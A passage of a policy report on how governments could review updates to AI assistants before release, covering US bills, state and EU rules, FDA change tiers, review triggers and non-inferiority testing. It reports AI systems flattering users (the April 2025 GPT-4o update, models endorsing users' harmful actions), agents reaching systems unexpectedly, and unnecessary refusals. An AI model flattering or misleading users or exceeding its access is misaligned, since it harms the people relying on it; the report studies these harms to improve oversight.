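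Londoño wants Congress to replace the present arrangement with a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do. Some campaigners for stronger rules also want a statute. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

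### The bills in Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In early December attention moved to three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

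| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and stage | Sen. Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December | Discussion draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan's revision of a July bill |
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Deployment of a frontier model, inside or outside the company | Frontier models; the July version required a report on each new or "substantially modified" one |
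| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators based inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Who decides | The government, whose approval is necessary for release | The Commerce Secretary, who can block release | The government, which can block a model |
| Grounds for refusal | Danger, as judged in the approval process | Unacceptable danger; models must also meet government standards | Danger, but with no binding federal safety standards |
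| Fixed review period | None reported | None reported | None reported |

MONITOR is the closest to drug approval because the developer may not release a model until the government agrees. Under SAFE AI, the government would test the model itself and could stop its release. The difference matters most when an agency is short of staff, because requiring approval then delays every release, while a regulator that can only object will let some models through without having had time to examine them properly.

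A fixed review period, like the FDA's target dates for drugs, would help in either case because a company could plan around it. Hashim and colleagues mention no target dates for review or minimum length of testing in the three bills.

SAFE AI would also let CAISI make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of the provisions would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. She said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs'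 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act changed considerably after July. The first version mainly required disclosure. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a public report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, due before or at deployment, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this let the developer decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The group also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private auditing market it relied on would take years to build. The revised bill partly answers both objections.

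Congress has other proposals to choose from. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models, as measured by computing power, to the Department of Energy for testing before sale (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework relies on federal standards and "continuous" testing by government and outside groups, but Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she had not decided how to enforce them.

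Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a different bill in September. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block certain unsafe models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court, an appeal that Anthropic lacked. The bill would also override state AI laws.

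Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with models already in use. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A federal statute would not necessarily make it easier for the government to stop a release. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it was under existing law. Clear limits on officials give companies the predictability that Londoño wants, but badly drafted limits could take away an emergency power that officials now have.

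### The 31 December deadline for auditors

The deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, met the administration's AI task force.

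The White House then announced that each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

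The published commitments do not give the auditor a veto over releases. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a model the next day without breaking its commitment. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible response to the incidents with AI agents in summer 2026, but it would do little to prevent an assistant from giving bad advice.

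### What states and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it. The largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in the report, and must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a minimum test result that a model must achieve or give state officials the power to block a release.

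California could still make these duties stricter or looser in practice by deciding, for example, how much detail a report needs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. The version that the legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have had to apply that ban to its own model, without a regulator's approval. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators dropped the ban when they brought the act closer to California's law.

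Illinois goes further in checking compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An annual audit can show that a company ignored its own framework, but a developer that releases a model every few weeks will have released many before the auditor reports.

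CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws of this kind, under which developers write and publish safety frameworks. But a federal draft from earlier in 2026, the Great American AI Act, could override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework proposed by July, but harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

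The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the European Commission a report on a model before putting it on the market, but they don't have to wait for approval. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that a developer add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses.

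Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, deal more directly with everyday conduct. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind users they know are children that they are talking to a machine. New York has a similar law, but neither state requires operators to test a new version before release. A federal proposal, the SAFE KIDS Act, would add design safeguards and parental settings, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), but its sponsors did not announce a requirement to test before release. A developer could therefore publish a protocol that looks approved, then release an update that makes the assistant worse at following it without anyone noticing.

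### Which harms can stop a release

Most of these rules and proposals concern catastrophes or cyberattacks. The June order covers only cyber abilities. California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) used similar figures. Cantwell's testing and the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill are also about catastrophic risk.

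The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have passed nearly all of these government requirements, for the same reasons it fell outside OpenAI's own thresholds. At most, OpenAI might have had to publish a report if the update counted as a substantial modification, and that report would have focused on other dangers.

The Great American AI Act's definition of catastrophic risk omits the words "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A broad reading could therefore let a regulator add up many smaller injuries from the same fault. The regulator would still have to show that the assistant had contributed to them, and flattery would qualify as a catastrophic risk only if the deaths or serious injuries reached the threshold.

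Requirements could also depend on how many people use a model. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require developers of models with more than 10 million monthly users to publish safety-test results and known risks (Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*), but it would not hold back a release. Gary Marcus had a similar concern about the number of users when he wanted review in 2023.

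Some authorities can already act on everyday harm. European law defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, and separately bans manipulative AI that is likely to cause significant harm. The FDA can refuse to authorize an assistant that its developer sells for diagnosis or treatment. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. A regulator can therefore stop an assistant because of how it talks to people, but in this case it acted after the product was already in use.

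The pattern therefore holds for review before release in the United States, except for medical products. It is weaker in Europe and for review after release. The table shows the situation in December 2026, with the three federal bills in the last row.

| Who | Power over a release | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can hold back or withdraw any version | Any, though its formal thresholds mostly concern severe harm |
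| Auditor under the White House accord | Can examine the company; no published veto | Model safety, especially unexpected access to other systems |
| NSA and partner agencies | Can test a model if the developer offers it; no veto under the June order | Cyberattacks |
| Commerce Department | Can restrict access through export controls | National security |
| State attorneys general in California and, from January 2027, New York | Can seek fines for breaking disclosure rules | Mainly catastrophic incidents |
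| European Commission | Can demand safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Systemic risks, including some to public health and rights |
| FDA | Can refuse a product that needs its authorisation | Harm from assistants sold for medical purposes |
| Courts | Can award damages or order changes, usually after someone has been hurt | Any harm that existing law recognises, including to one user |
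| Commerce Department under MONITOR, SAFE AI or FRONTIER | Could block a release | Serious dangers from frontier models |

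## Which changes to an assistant should trigger review

A testing rule has to define which changes it covers before it can specify the tests they require. California's SB 53 applies to a new or "substantially modified" model, as did the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but "substantially" can be read in many ways. A rule that covers too little would let a developer change how an assistant treats millions of people without testing the change, but one that covers too much would make developers wait for official review even to correct a typing error in a system prompt.

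### Behaviour can change under the same name

A new model name is the easiest trigger to check, but it would not have prompted a review of the sycophantic update of April 2025, because the model was still called GPT-4o.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. OpenAI can update the model behind such a name without telling anyone.

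The "pinned" versions that developers offer are supposed to stay the same, but they can drift too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a pinned model's bias halved while a closely related one did not change. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in 100% under the configuration the researchers later recovered. Their explanation is that customers can pin a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) but not the software that serves it.

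Some of the evidence is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents and found a strong effect in May but none in June, with eight runs each time. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a result of exactly zero in all eight runs could also come from an undetected fault. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a security test the next day. That may be chance, since a model can write different code each time.

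A model's name is still some guide to how it will behave. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how chatbots scored political actions in the weeks before the US midterm elections. After 25 days, the scores of four of the systems had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while their scores differed from those of other models on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88. So switching models usually changed the scores more than waiting 25 days did. But the study compared each model with other models, not with its successor, and some of the drift may have come from news that the chatbots found on the web.

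Few public measurements exist of the effects of a single prompt edit or routing change. The best evidence on prompts is still OpenAI's emergency edit in April 2025, which made GPT-4o less sycophantic. A prompt edit could presumably add as much bad behaviour as it can remove. Outsiders can rarely study such changes because they don't know when they happen. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the version a developer documented for a regulator may not be the one its customers are using. Any review trigger therefore requires a dated log of every change, including changes that don't need review.

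### How drug law sorts changes

Drug companies also change their products after approval, for example by buying new equipment or moving production to another factory. The FDA doesn't review all of these changes in advance. It explained in the Federal Register that some have a significant potential to affect safety or effectiveness and others have less. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) sorts them into three tiers under 21 CFR 314.70.

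| Potential for an adverse effect | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get the FDA's approval before distributing the changed drug | Most changes to the formula; changes that may affect sterility |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before distribution or, for some changes, by the time it starts | Equipment of a different design for making a protein drug; a stronger warning on the label |
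| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Removing an ingredient that only adds colour; replacing equipment with the same design |

The company first decides which tier a change belongs in, but the FDA can overrule it. During the 30 days, the agency can tell the company that the change needs approval, and the company must then wait for it. If the FDA later disapproves a manufacturing change that is already in use, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug. The company must assess the effects of every manufacturing change before distributing the drug made with it, even if it will only report the change at the end of the year.

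Drug makers can add most new safety warnings to a label as soon as the FDA receives notice of them. If the FDA had to approve the wording first, patients would go on taking the drug without the warning during the review.

A company can also submit a protocol that states which tests it will run on a certain type of change and what results would show no adverse effect. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may fall into a lower tier that needs less review. Changing the active ingredient, however, makes a different drug, so the company has to file a new application.

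### The test for device software

For devices with 510(k) clearance, the main question is whether a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". If it could, the maker needs a new clearance, as it does for a major change in intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) takes the maker through a series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, it probably needs no new submission.
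2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, probably no submission.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new safeguard against such harm? Then the maker probably needs clearance.
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the maker probably needs clearance here too.

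The maker answers these questions itself and keeps a record for inspectors. Significant effects include good ones, so a company that rewrites its software to substantially improve patients' results still needs clearance. This matters for assistants because companies don't intend to make an assistant's personality worse when they change it.

If the maker's risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must submit it for review even when every routine test passes. If a test gives unexpected results, the maker must reconsider any decision not to submit. When the maker cannot estimate the probability of harm, which is common with software faults, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by severity alone.

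Two more of the FDA's principles would transfer well to assistants. A maker must assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, a check that OpenAI's combined update of April 2025 needed. The maker must also compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not just with the previous version. Suppose a rule for assistants required review when an update altered more than 5% of answers. A developer could release ten updates that each altered a different 2%, changing 20% of answers in total without triggering review. Comparing each version with the last reviewed one would trigger review at the third update.

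### Permission for changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This approach is a poor fit for software that learns from new data. To address this, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, which it first proposed in 2019. The maker describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

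Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product authorised by promising to fix it later. A device with 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The section bars companies from using a version changed under a plan as the predicate for another device, but FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) allows this once the agency has cleared that version in a later submission. The guidance also describes the three parts of a plan, and FDA's August 2025 edition keeps them.

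- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also states how often updates will come, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every user will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. If a change fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out.
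- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

A plan cannot cover a new intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself or for its maker to replace the model without restriction. A maker that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

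An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works in practice. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the targets the FDA had accepted for the original, both for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers kept patients used in training out of the final test. They also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

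Few companies have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents reported a testing protocol for 83% of those plans, and all four elements the researchers looked for in 72%.

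The researchers could not identify what was holding companies back. One likely reason is that the FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024. Another is that many makers don't plan to change their models. *AEGIS* describes the AI devices now on sale as generally locked after authorisation. The plans also have no track record with chatbots. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices in June 2026 and found no sign that any used generative AI.

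European law has a similar mechanism. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" to a medical AI system requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance, but the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The EU's draft changes to its device law would add plans like the FDA's. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that these plans would help only with changes a company can foresee when it applies, and says that the cost of reassessment already leads many makers to sell a fixed model.

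Assistant developers would also struggle to foresee some changes. They could describe in advance how they will retrain a model on newer data with the same reward signals, or route questions between two models that have both passed review, but they could not describe next year's base model. The medical plans also depend on a fixed intended use, which a general assistant doesn't have. A plan for an assistant would need some other boundary, such as a list of behaviours that must stay within measured limits.

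### Four possible triggers

Training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, is the trigger in the EU's AI Act and in many proposals for frontier models. It is fairly objective and suits tests for dangerous capabilities. But it would miss nearly all behaviour updates, since editing a system prompt uses no training compute. A developer could also stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. False alarms would be a lesser problem, because a new large model for a consumer assistant warrants testing anyway, although *Certified Safe*, which relies on a compute threshold, lists the difficulty of filtering out safe models among its five main challenges.

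The drug rules base review on the type of change and its potential for harm. A developer knows what it is changing, so it can apply this trigger before running any tests. But a company could avoid review by calling a personality update a bug fix, or by putting new instructions about tone in the system prompt because a change to post-training would need approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), commenting on the FDA's ideas for generative AI devices, warned that with sharp category lines, "manufacturers may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber represents companies that would have to follow the rules, but its point is sound. This trigger would also lead to unnecessary reviews quite often, because many prompt edits are trivial. It is hard to estimate how often while developers keep most edits private.

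A more direct method is to measure how far behaviour has shifted on a fixed set of prompts. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure, *D*. Testers send the same requests to the old and the new version and note which type of outcome each one chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Then they calculate:

$$D = \frac{\text{requests on which the two versions choose differently}}{\text{all requests in the test set}}$$ If the new version answers 40 out of 1,000 requests that the old one declined, and nothing else changes, *D* is 4%. That may be an improvement, so the number can only show which requests someone should look at.

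*D* also does not measure changes in the content of answers. Honest criticism of a business plan and empty praise for it both count as answering, so an update that makes the assistant more sycophantic might score close to zero. *RADE* recommends also scoring the content of the answers.

The false alarm rate depends on how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they found that the same version gave a different answer when asked again in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Those figures are old and would vary with the task. If 7% of answers change on repetition, a rule that triggers review when more than 5% of answers to 1,000 independent prompts differ would flag almost every release, even if the model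 had not changed. A 9% limit would raise a false alarm less than once in 100 releases.

Under the higher limit, ten dangerous new answers about suicide would go undetected, because they would add only one percentage point, too little to distinguish from random variation. A rule therefore needs separate measures for serious subjects. The finding that one kind of bias halved while another held steady also suggests this. But 20 independent measures, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would give an 18% chance of at least one false alarm per release. Running the prompts again after an alarm would remove most false alarms with little extra testing.

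A developer could evade a fixed test by training on its prompts, or by choosing prompts on which its assistant rarely changes. An outside body could make this harder by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly. *RADE* recommends using a fresh set of prompts alongside the permanent one. The test should also include long conversations, where Kirgis and colleagues found their reversal.

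The more users an assistant has, the more people a fault can harm. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 would harm 5,000 people if it reached the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. But a rule requiring review above 10 million users would cover every change to a large assistant, however trivial, and no change to a small companion app with vulnerable users. A company could also avoid review by dividing a product among several brands. If the rule counted only people who had received the update, a trial on 1% of ChatGPT's users would have reached 5 million people without triggering review.

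None of the four criteria is good enough alone. The most workable combination would use the type of change to set a default tier and the measured shift to move a change to a higher one. As in the FDA's device guidance, a good score would not move a change to a lower tier unless the developer had agreed a plan in advance. The number of users could determine how large the test must be, and compute could determine which models need tests for dangerous capabilities.

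### Seven changes sorted into tiers

If the drug tiers were adapted to assistants, "approval first" might mean that a reviewer must agree before release. "Notice" would mean that the developer sends its test results before release and may go ahead unless the reviewer objects. "Record" would mean that the developer enters the change in a log that an inspector can read later.

| Change | Default tier | What would alter it |
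|---|---|---|
| New base model | Approval first | Nothing |
| Personality update | Approval first | Notice, if an authorised plan covers it and the results stay within the plan's limits |
| New reward signal | Approval first | Notice, if the developer only adjusts the weight of an existing signal |
| System prompt edit | Notice | Record, if it concerns only dates or formatting; approval first, if measured behaviour shifts too far |
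| Memory feature | Approval first | Notice, for later adjustments |
| Routing change | Notice | Approval first, if sensitive questions would go to a model not reviewed for them |
| Urgent safety fix | Release at once, with notice the same day | Record, if it only restores a reviewed version |

A new base model is the closest equivalent to a new active ingredient in a drug, because test results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one. A personality update arguably belongs in the same tier because its purpose is to change how the assistant treats people. OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the number of reviews would have been manageable if each was reasonably short. Developers will still object that this is too much review for a change of tone.

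A new reward signal changes what training encourages, and the developer may not discover the effect until the model is finished, as happened when OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings as a signal. The review requirement should apply when the developer wants to release a model trained with the new signal, so that researchers remain free to experiment.

Memory belongs in the top tier at its first launch because it makes answers depend on a user's history, which a test of single prompts doesn't include. Routing is harder to place. Moving arithmetic questions to a cheaper model is harmless if the answers remain correct, but moving messages from people in distress could matter a great deal, even if both models have passed review for other uses. The developer should therefore test the complete assistant with its routing and filters on.

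Urgent fixes need the same exception as drug warnings. A rule requiring 30 days' notice of every prompt edit would have forbidden OpenAI's emergency edit. Rollback is a simpler case because it returns the assistant to a version that has already passed. Device makers, similarly, can usually restore a cleared specification without a new submission. Developers could abuse the exception by calling ordinary updates urgent. To prevent this, the rule could require them to identify the harm they are trying to stop and submit the fix for normal review afterwards. The reviewer could order the fix withdrawn if the evidence was poor, but withdrawal would need care because it would restore the version that was causing harm.

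## What evidence should decide whether an update is released

A rule that requires review of a change to an assistant must also state the standard that test results have to meet before the developer can release it. Test results held to such a standard are called gating evidence. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o without such a standard for sycophancy.

### How to specify a gate

A gate specifies the behaviour to measure, what to compare the result with, the threshold and who scores the answers. The narrow test suggested earlier measures whether an assistant endorses a user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A rule could define a failure as any conversation in which the assistant supports the plan without telling the user to check with a doctor or pharmacist first. Clinicians could score the conversations without knowing which version of the assistant produced them.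 The rule would set a maximum failure rate, or a maximum increase over the current version's rate.

A second measure should count unnecessary refusals. Under this definition, an assistant that refused to discuss medicines at all would never fail the test, but it would be useless to someone who wanted to know whether to take a tablet with food.

Test scores are less precise than an exact pass mark suggests, because scorers disagree. In October 2025 OpenAI described a review in which mental health clinicians rated more than 1,800 of its models' answers. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so a model could pass or fail a 95% threshold depending on which clinicians scored it. Written criteria with examples and second opinions on disputed answers help make scoring more consistent. A language model can score far more conversations than clinicians can, but it may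 give high scores to the same flattering style that the test is meant to detect. Someone should therefore compare a sample of its scores with human scores.

The threshold can be absolute, for example a failure rate of no more than 5%, however often the current version fails. A first release needs this kind of threshold because there is no earlier version to compare it with. But the same threshold would also let a developer whose assistant fails 1% of the time release an update that fails almost five times as often.

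An update can also be judged by non-inferiority, a standard from drug trials that requires the new version to be no worse than the current one by more than a set margin. This protects the quality a developer has already achieved, but doesn't require a bad assistant to improve. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of cases in a test of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. The update would pass almost any non-inferiority test, but it fell short of the company's standards in 9% of cases. A rule for serious subjects therefore needs both a non-inferiority test and an absolute minimum standard.

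### A worked example of non-inferiority

Suppose that the current version fails in 4.0% of 5,000 test conversations about stopping a medicine, and the new version fails in 4.2% of another 5,000. The margin is one percentage point. The observed difference is only 0.2 points, but chance affects both figures, so the gate should use a confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data. With *p* for each failure rate and *n* for the number of conversations per version, the 95% interval is approximately:

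$$(p_{new} - p_{old}) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_{new}(1-p_{new})}{n} + \frac{p_{old}(1-p_{old})}{n}}$$

Here it runs from 0.58 points better to 0.98 points worse. Even the worst end is inside the margin, so the new version passes.

If the developer had run only 2,000 conversations per version and found the same two rates, the interval would run from 1.03 points better to 1.43 points worse, and the new version would not pass. It would have passed under a rule that required only "no statistically significant difference". Such a rule gives developers a reason to run small, uninformative tests, whereas non-inferiority requires them to gather enough evidence to rule out a serious decline.

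The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If the developer made all 5,000 by rewording 50 scenarios, the conversations contain much less information, so the true interval is wider.

How much worse an update may perform than the current version depends on the harm a bad answer could do, so statistics cannot set this margin. If a million users a month asked about stopping a medicine, a rise of one percentage point in bad answers would mean 10,000 more of them each month. That might be tolerable if the only fault were tone, but not if the answers gave bad advice about insulin.

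A version can also pass when the data show that it is worse. With 50,000 conversations per version, if failures rise from 4.0% to 4.4%, the interval for the increase is 0.15 to 0.65 points, which is entirely above zero but within the margin. If ten updates in a row each added 0.4 points and the developer compared each one only with the version before, each would very probably pass. The failure rate would then have doubled to 8%, a gradual decline that drug researchers call "biocreep".

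The remedy is to compare every update with a fixed reference version, as with the trigger for review. In this example, that would probably stop the second update and almost certainly the third. The reference should change only when a new version has been shown to be better. An absolute ceiling gives further protection.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Offline evaluations are the easiest to turn into a release requirement because the old and new versions can be given the same prompts and anyone with access can repeat the test. They work well for detecting factual errors, unnecessary refusals and dangerous answers to direct questions, but they reveal little about how people will use the assistant. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and to 1,298 people in Britain.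 Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without them. Some users left out important details, and some missed the correct suggestion among those they received.

Simulated conversations can reveal faults that build up over many turns, such as an assistant gradually accepting a user's delusion. One model plays the user, and another often scores the transcript. Petri, a free tool Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. A developer can run thousands of these conversations without exposing anyone to a bad answer. But a simulated user may be more articulate or patient than a frightened person. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients and found that the simulations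 did not predict the failures seen with real people.

Expert testers can catch a fault that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's testers nearly did in April 2025. But a few people cannot hold enough conversations to estimate reliably how often a fault occurs, and a judgement such as "feels slightly off" is hard to turn into a pass mark. A rule could instead require the developer to respond to a written objection by designing a test for the suspected fault and running it before release.

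A/B tests measure how real users with real problems respond to a new version, so they can show whether people abandon it, rephrase their questions more often or complain. The results depend mostly on which outcome the developer chooses to measure. Thumbs-up ratings did not reveal the sycophancy in GPT-4o, but automated scoring of conversations sampled from the same test might have. An A/B test can't show what happens after users close the app unless the developer asks them. It also exposes people to the version under test, usually without their knowledge, so a developer should first rule out serious faults by other means.

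Controlled trials randomly assign volunteers to different versions of an assistant and measure what happens to them outside the conversation. Of these methods, only trials can show directly whether a version improves or worsens people's lives. But they are slow, expensive and too small to detect rare harms such as suicide.

### Sycophancy, crisis and reliance

In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The chatbots gave way in about 58% of cases. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of all cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%. A release test based on the overall figure would penalise a model for accepting corrections, so it should count only changes from right to wrong.

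Factual questions also fail to detect the kind of sycophancy that worried OpenAI's users, which was flattery about their decisions and relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They still rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

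This is good evidence that the behaviour affects people, because the researchers assigned the models at random. But they measured attitudes shortly after the conversation and did not establish whether anyone lost a friend.

Researchers have used both single questions and longer conversations to test how chatbots respond to people in crisis. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Thirteen clinicians had first rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the highest-risk questions, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. A developer that asked each question once would have missed much of that variation.

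OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation covered harder and longer exchanges. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The company also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people a week. Because the test set consisted of difficult cases, its 9% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of those people received a bad answer.

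The same update met OpenAI's standards on emotional reliance in 97% of test conversations, up from 50%. The test checks whether the assistant encourages an unhealthy attachment at the expense of the user's other relationships. OpenAI wrote the standards, built the test and scored the results, so an outsider would want to know which conversations made up the 50%.

Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. In every group, those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, or heavier use to loneliness.

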